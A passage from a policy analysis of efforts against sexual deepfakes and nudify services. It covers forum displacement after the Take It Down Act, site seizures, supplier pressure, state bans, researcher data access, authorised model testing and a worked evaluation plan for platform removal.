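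The increases also seem too large to be explained by migration from MrDeepfakes alone. That site's reported growth between late 2023 and its closure averages roughly 350 new videos a week. Site A alone gained about twice as many posts. It also gained about 2,500 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, though some may have been counted more than once. An earlier study had found only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. Some viewers may have become contributors, but nobody tracked individual users between sites, so the number who moved is unknown.

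The Act also covers real intimate images, and some donor categories, such as Site B's "Voyeur", may contain real NCII. If the law discouraged people from posting it, the synthetic control would be too low and the estimated rise in deepfakes too high.

The study is therefore good evidence that posting on these forums did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that the vote or the closure increased it. Its claims that the Act's passage "caused" increases are stronger than its method can support.

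### Why the forums may differ from mainstream platforms

The data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before the Act's removal rules took effect. The study therefore measures how people reacted to a new law and the loss of a large site, not whether the removal rules work.

People who posted deepfakes during those months had also seen little enforcement of the criminal ban. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes charges brought a year after the Act became law against two men accused of posting thousands of images and videos. Their alleged victims included acquaintances, celebrities and elected officials. Such cases might deter people more than the House vote did, but the study's data ended too early to show this.

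The removal rules may have less effect on these forums than on mainstream platforms. Site A appears to ignore removal requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. On 4chan, posts disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could process a request. Site B, however, generally complies with requests. A company such as Meta has far more to lose from breaking the law, and a fake posted on Facebook or Instagram is more likely to reach the victim's friends and colleagues.

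If mainstream platforms removed these images reliably, some users would probably move to forums like Site A. Posting on the forums would then rise even if the total number of people seeing such images fell. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts and contributors but not views, so their data could not show whether removal had reduced the total audience or only moved it to the forums.

The closure of MrDeepfakes may have reduced exposure for the same reason. The site had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and closing it made a large collection harder to find, at least until someone posted the videos elsewhere. Indicator considers the closure progress in limiting the spread of such images, but notes that they are as easy to make as ever.

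An earlier American law is a partial precedent. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating two weeks after Congress passed a pair of bills against sex trafficking. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found that advertisements and visits to foreign sites rose significantly within months. However, sellers of sex depended on advertising for their income, so they had a stronger reason to find a new site than someone who posts deepfakes for fun.

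### Seizures and lawsuits

Authorities have since acted directly against several deepfake sites. American officials seized two domains in June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted them to the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. TechSpot reports that French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, and that it had 4 million views a month.

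In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized a larger group of domains, whose sites published and sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). In October, the FBI and French authorities seized two more sites, which carried CSAM and AI deepfakes, and arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running them, according to CyberScoop's *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (2026).

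Seizing a domain takes away a site's address but not necessarily its files, so the operator may be able to put them up at a new address. The Manhattan district attorney's office says it will watch for this. An arrest makes a return less likely. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reports that French police made an arrest in each of the June and October cases, while the Manhattan district attorney declined to say whether arrests would follow. Losing the files can also close a site for good, judging by MrDeepfakes' closing notice.

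The size of a seized site is only an upper limit on the immediate benefit of seizing it. If half of the 4 million monthly views in the June case moved to similar sites, the net reduction would be 2 million views a month. No published study appears to have measured traffic or posting on rival sites before and after any of the 2026 seizures.

Lawsuits have also closed some nudify services. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 such websites, and by June 2025 his office had announced that ten had closed. In July, Lakatos found 85 operating and called the industry "remarkably resilient". Customers still had plenty of alternatives, but we don't know how many sites there would have been without the lawsuits, so this doesn't prove that the lawsuits failed.

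ISD found a more direct sign of displacement in 2025, when advertisers were using the names of defunct tools to attract people searching for those tools. Some former customers were evidently still looking for a service, and rival services expected to gain their business.

### Which suppliers are hard to replace

Governments and campaigners can put pressure on the companies that these sites depend on, instead of pursuing each site. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology that help people make, share, find or profit from synthetic NCII. They call for research into how action against one affects the others, but they don't rank them by how easily users or operators could replace them. The evidence on six of them suggests that some are much easier to replace than others.

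| Supplier | What has happened | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Civitai banned likenesses of real people in 2025, and users moved over 5,000 models to Hugging Face | Other repositories, private copies |
| Payment companies | Many nudify sites show card logos but route payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries | Cryptocurrency, Telegram's own currency |
| Hosting and related services | MrDeepfakes closed after losing a provider | Other providers, if the operator has kept the files |
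| Advertising networks | Meta removed many advertisements, and advertisers switched to vaguer wording | Search results, paid referrals |
| App stores | Apple and Google removed dozens of openly labelled apps | Websites, photo editors with the same abilities |
| Search engines | 47 state attorneys general asked three companies in 2025 to steer users away from this material | Bookmarks, links from other users |

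Displacement can be incomplete, as happened with Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 "Celebrity" models there, so the roughly 5,000 that reappeared on Hugging Face equal about 15% of that number. The share that survived is probably higher, because people could also have kept copies or shared them privately. Still, a casual user looking for a model of a particular person would have had fewer public ones to choose from.

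Payment pressure is limited because much of this activity is free. On 4chan, for example, volunteers fulfil requests without payment. Nudify services do depend on income, but some can take payment without cards. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing card payments, and ISD found that some nudify websites and most of the Telegram bots accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google could therefore restrict one of the substitutes for card payments. An unfamiliar payment method may also reduce a service's sales.

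Sites that host synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) rely largely on a few companies for hosting and related services. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports on a study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, who checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026. They found 88 sites hosting synthetic NCII, 38 of them dedicated to it. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Protonmail as the dominant providers. Google said it could not investigate without knowing the domains.

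Many sites use the same provider, but they may not depend on it. Cloudflare and Google are popular with websites of every kind, and a site that loses one email or security service can usually find another. The five companies could cause a lot of disruption at once if they acted together, but the effect would last only if other providers refused the same customers.

App stores and search engines are harder to replace because they supply an audience. An operator can rent a server from hundreds of companies, but most people get their apps from Apple or Google. Mainstream companies depend on the stores too. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. Such a threat could matter much more to Grok's developer than to a nudify website that has never had an app.

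### Bans on nudify tools

Banning the tools themselves avoids having to persuade each supplier, but the wording of the ban affects where users can go next. Ding and colleagues compare several state laws. Tennessee's covers tools designed to make the prohibited images, so it can reach a nudify service before anyone proves that the service has harmed a particular person, but it may miss a general photo editor that does the same thing. Arkansas's law can reach that editor if its developer lacks reasonable safeguards, but only after someone has used it to make such images.

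Minnesota passed a broader ban in May 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it, whatever its main purpose. The law does not cover the underlying models, so people could still run one privately.

A local ban is difficult to enforce against a foreign service. Even if the service blocks visitors from the state or country with the ban, as several sites have done in Britain, some will use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be elsewhere. Site B's administrators have openly encouraged British users to do this to get around age checks. Recorded visits from the place with the ban would then fall more than actual use there.

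Bans and criminal penalties may also move the activity where researchers can't see it. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make images in private as sharing them becomes legally riskier. If they stop sharing the images, fewer people will see each one, but the number made could stay the same or grow, and would be harder to count.

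### The case for making it inconvenient

Even measures that committed users can evade may stop people who would make an image only if it were easy. In a hypothetical year, 800 casual users make one picture each and 200 committed users make 20 each. Governments and companies then make the tools harder to find, which deters 75% of the casual users but only 5% of the committed ones.

| | Casual users | Committed users | Total |
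|---|---|---|---|
| People making pictures, before | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| People making pictures, after | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Pictures, before | 800 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Pictures, after | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |

The number of people making pictures falls by 61%, but the number of pictures by only 17%. The number of victims could fall by much more than 17% if committed users make many pictures of the same few women. A study of dedicated forums would probably miss most of this benefit, because casual users are less likely to post there.

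The surge on X is the best evidence that convenience matters. Nudify services had been available for years, yet Grok's output grew about 14-fold within days of X making image editing easier. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, argues that building the tool into X's interface enabled large-scale abuse. Convenience was not the only cause, because Musk's posts also gave the feature a lot of publicity and many of the pictures were milder than what nudify services sell. But it seems very unlikely that most of those users would otherwise have sought out a specialised website.

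Casual users may also account for a large share of the abuse. In the Delft team's data, 44% of confirmed cases came from users who appeared only once, though some of them were probably repeat users.

Patane found that nudify services were still expanding and adapting in the months to March 2026, despite regulation and moderation. This is a good reason to doubt that such measures will eliminate the industry, but they may still have slowed its growth.

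An obstacle deters fewer casual users when the next option is easy. A teenager who finds no nudify app in an app store can type the same words into a search engine. In 2023 the researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures, and 99.69% of those that combined a name with "deepfake" returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. App-store removals are therefore likely to deter many more people if search engines also stop linking to the websites.

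## Getting the data needed to judge effectiveness

Most of the records needed to judge whether a removal rule or a ban has worked belong to the companies under evaluation.

| What the evaluator needs | What it is for | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Total uploads and views | Turning a count into a share | The platform |
| A random sample of them | Finding harmful images that nobody reported | The platform, though outsiders can sometimes sample public posts |
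| Times of upload, report and removal | Measuring delay | The platform; a victim or helpline may know when she reported the image |
| Views before removal | Measuring exposure | The platform; some sites also show a view count while a post is up |
| Reappearances | Checking whether removal lasts | The platform, if it keeps hashes; victims who keep searching |
| Mistakes in both directions | Measuring missed images and wrongful removals | The platform has its decisions, but often only the people involved know whether there was consent |

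### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Researchers can't test whether an image generator will produce CSAM by prompting it for some, because a successful test would create an illegal image. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025 acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing their models for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. In the US, the court ruling that may protect private possession of wholly AI-generated images does not protect producing them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, so it would be little help to testers.

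Britain is creating an exception for authorised testers. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that give these testers a defence to a list of offences, including making indecent images of children, creating fake intimate images of adults and possessing a model adapted to produce CSAM. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge a fee for it and withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

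The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government also promises a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect the researchers' wellbeing. The foundation already has legal permission to view and keep CSAM, and has offered to audit models before and after release.

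The power to make these regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but no tester is protected until Parliament approves the regulations and ministers then authorise that tester. The UK Government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives no date for either step.

The Act also leaves testing voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that campaigners wanted mandatory safeguards. A member of Parliament later asked what effect compulsory testing would have. The minister gave no estimate but said that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

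If testing is voluntary, careful developers are the most likely to take part, so the published results could make models in general look safer than they are. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because an authorised tester could download one and test it without the developer's help.

The defence covers tests of technology that might create prohibited material. As worded, it does not seem to cover a university measuring how well a classifier detects CSAM. The university could send its software to an organisation that may lawfully hold the images and have it run the test and return only the counts. If the classifier detected 1,900 of 2,000 randomly chosen AI images, its recall would be 95%, with a margin of about one percentage point. The university could measure the false-positive rate itself, because that requires only lawful pictures.

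### What platforms give researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying "systemic risks", which include gender-based violence. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how companies responded when AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group that studies automated systems, asked for data to help it detect nudify services.

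| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| X | Refused the June 2025 request and did not answer a complaint in July or later emails to staff |
| Apple and Google | Gave access to app-store data fairly easily |
| Meta | Offers an official tool, but with burdensome terms, some of which make it harder to report content that breaks the rules |

X said AlgorithmWatch had failed to show that its project concerned systemic risks in the EU. That is hard to accept, since the project was about tools for sexualising people without their consent. Other researchers have received identically worded refusals, which suggests that X did not consider each request on its merits. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act, including by failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh welcomes the fine but considers it a hesitant response to such long-running violations.

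Studies that use public data can produce different results. AlgorithmWatch's early tests suggested that obvious nudify apps were hard to find in the two app stores, whereas ISD found many there in March 2026. The two groups may have used different search terms or searched at different times. Public data also leave out most of what an evaluator needs to judge removal, such as the reports a platform received and the posts it deleted. The Digital Services Act has a separate procedure for non-public data, in which regulators vet the researchers.

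Some of the data that platforms publish are false. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz describes thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudify apps. The law required the advertisements to disclose who paid and who benefited, but these details were fictitious or impossible to verify. Advertisements aimed at Singapore and Taiwan had legitimate details, most of which pointed to Southeast Asia. Meta could evidently collect usable information where it had to, so the unreliable details in the EU were probably due to weak checking.

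Researchers can collect some data without help from platforms. Shultz searched about two dozen deepfake sites for the names of roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies and found dozens of them. Women were far more likely to appear than men. Legislators in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were less likely to appear, which he takes as a sign that such laws can deter people.

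The finding about gender is much stronger than the one about laws, because gender varies among the 2,200 legislators while the law varies only between the eight countries. Those countries also differ in language, in how famous their politicians are abroad and in much else. The results are preliminary, and a search for names misses any image posted without the person's name. Shultz concludes that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

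Encrypted private messages are even harder to study, because the platform can't see the images in them. According to Martin, Ofcom's November guidance lets platforms judge a whole encrypted group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. A count of groups banned this way would mostly measure how openly they advertise, so it would fall if organisers chose blander names, even if members shared as much as before.

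### What platforms should publish about removal requests

The Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to publish anything about the requests they receive. On the day the removal rules took effect, Riana Pfefferkorn asked platforms in Techdirt to add these figures to the transparency reports that many already issue once or twice a year. She wanted them to publish:

- how many requests they received, and from how many different people
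- what share they granted and what share they rejected as invalid
- how many requests concerned adults, minors and people of unknown age
- the average time to removal
- how many removed images they later restored
- which companies filed requests on other people's behalf, and how many each filed
- how they count a request that falls under several laws, such as one about a minor's nude selfie

She also asked for their policies on judging requests, hearing appeals, punishing repeat offenders and handling sexualised pictures that fall outside the Act, such as bikini edits.

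Even a willing company would have had little to publish by early December 2026. The rules had applied for only six weeks when the first half of the year ended. Pfefferkorn accepted that reports on that period might come too soon, but thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable deadline. A company that reports every six months can't have figures for a full half-year under the rules until January 2027, although one that reports quarterly could publish some earlier.

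An average removal time can hide serious delays. If a platform removes 99 images in one hour each and another after 1,000 hours, the average is about 11 hours, well within the 48-hour limit. The share removed within 48 hours and the longest delays would be more informative. A low number of restored images is reassuring only if people can appeal removals, because a platform with no appeals process might restore none.

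### How 99% removal can leave most of the harm

Suppose users of a platform post 5,000 synthetic non-consensual intimate images in a month. Each would get 1,000 views if it stayed up. Victims report 1,000 of the images, and the platform removes 990 of those after an average of 400 views each.

| Images | Number | Views each | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported and removed | 990 | 400 | 396,000 |
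| Reported and left up | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Never reported | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000,000 |
| **All** | **5,000** | | **4,406,000** |

The platform can truthfully say that it removed 99% of reported images. The 5,000 images would have had 5 million views without any removals, so the platform prevented 594,000 views, or about 12%.

The 99% could also depend on which reports the platform counts. If it had received 1,650 requests and rejected 650 as invalid, it would have granted only 60% of all requests but could still report removing 99% of the images in valid ones. Pfefferkorn's list would show this because it includes the share of requests rejected. But it would not include the 4,000 images that nobody reported, which a platform can find only by sampling what people see.

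### An evaluation plan for one platform

Suppose a platform plans to review reports of synthetic NCII faster and to block copies of images it has removed. It agrees to let an independent team evaluate the change. The results below are invented.

The team first measures prevalence by views. Before the change, it draws a random sample of one million views and finds that 500 were of apparent synthetic NCII. Six months later, a new sample of the same size contains 250. Both counts will include some views of consensual images, but the comparison is still useful if reviewers apply the same definition each time and the share of those views stays about the same.

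Prevalence might have fallen anyway, so the team takes the same measurements on a similar site that has not changed its rules. The count there falls from 400 to 360, or 10%. Without the rule change, the first platform's count would presumably also have fallen by 10%, from 500 to 450. The estimated effect is therefore a drop from 450 to 250, or 44%, not the 50% that a simple before-and-after comparison gives.

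| Views in each of the four samples | Estimated reduction | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 44% | From a 71% fall to a 7% rise |
| 1,000,000 | 44% | From a 55% fall to a 32% fall |

Samples of 100,000 views would contain only 25 to 50 harmful views each, too few to rule out that the change had no effect. The true ranges would be wider than those in the table if many harmful views were of the same few images. Labelling a million views at five seconds each would take nearly 1,400 hours, so the team would probably sample risky-looking content more heavily, as Pinterest does.

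The comparison site should not be one that the platform's users are likely to move to. If they took their images there, its count would rise and make the change look more effective than it was. The team should track those likely destinations separately to check for displacement. Several comparison sites, combined into a synthetic control, would be better than one.

To test the reporting system, the team posts and reports nude images of invented adults, much as Li and colleagues did on X. The platform agrees beforehand to treat these reports as valid, but doesn't tell its moderators which reports are tests. The team files 150 reports over ten weeks, varying the accounts, the languages and the women's apparent ethnicity. If the platform removes 141 of the images within 48 hours, the removal rate is 94%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A helpline records how long removal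 takes for real victims who agree to take part. If their images stay up longer, the test reports may be easier to process than real ones, or moderators may have learned to recognise the tests.

The team then tracks how often removed images reappear. The platform keeps hashes of 400 removed images and checks new uploads against them for 90 days after each removal. The team counts blocked attempts separately from copies that users could see. If visible copies of 60 images appear, the reappearance rate is 15%. This is a minimum, because a heavily edited copy may not match the stored hash. Facial recognition could find more copies, but the team would use it only for victims who had agreed.

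Finally, the team audits the platform's decisions. Reviewers examine 400 removed images and 400 that the platform left up after a report, without knowing which are which.

| Platform's decision | Wrong in the sample | Error rate | All such decisions | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 36 of 400 | 9% | 10,000 | 900 |
| Left up | 20 of 400 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |

The estimated error counts differ far more than the error rates because the platform removed five times as many images as it left up. Wrongful removals and missed images cause different harms, so the team should report them separately. If the team can't determine from the images or the people involved whether there was consent, it should record the case as undecided.

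### Ethical limits and privacy

The team should never make test images of children, even invented ones, for these reports. It should also check that the invented adults don't resemble real people, put the images behind adult-content warnings where possible, and delete any that remain when the test ends. Test reports take moderators' time away from real victims, so the team should file only about two a day. A reviewer who comes across suspected CSAM while labelling the samples should pass it to the staff responsible for reporting it and keep no copy.

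Authorised testing of models creates illegal images that someone could leak. Testers can reduce this risk by deleting each image as soon as they have scored it. A public ranking of open-weight models by how readily they produce CSAM would help offenders choose one, so testers should give detailed results only to developers and regulators.

Victims may reasonably object to wider access to platform data, because they may not want researchers to look at images they have just had removed. Researchers can do most of the evaluation without opening the images, by using times, counts and hashes to measure delays, views and reappearances. The error audit does require people to look at images, so it should use as few as possible and take place on the platform's own systems. Published tables can also identify people when the numbers are small, for instance if they show a single request about a minor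 in a small country. Platforms can avoid this by combining small groups.

Vetting researchers is also justified, because someone could pose as one to collect intimate images or monitor political opponents. But the platform under study shouldn't have the final say. X's standard refusal shows how easily a company can use an eligibility test to block scrutiny. An independent regulator is a better judge, provided researchers can challenge its decisions too.

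The privacy objection is strongest for encrypted messages. Sampling them at random would give someone access to the private conversations of people who are not suspected of anything, and better statistics don't justify that. Surveys and helpline records give much rougher estimates, but the people in them have chosen to describe what happened to them.
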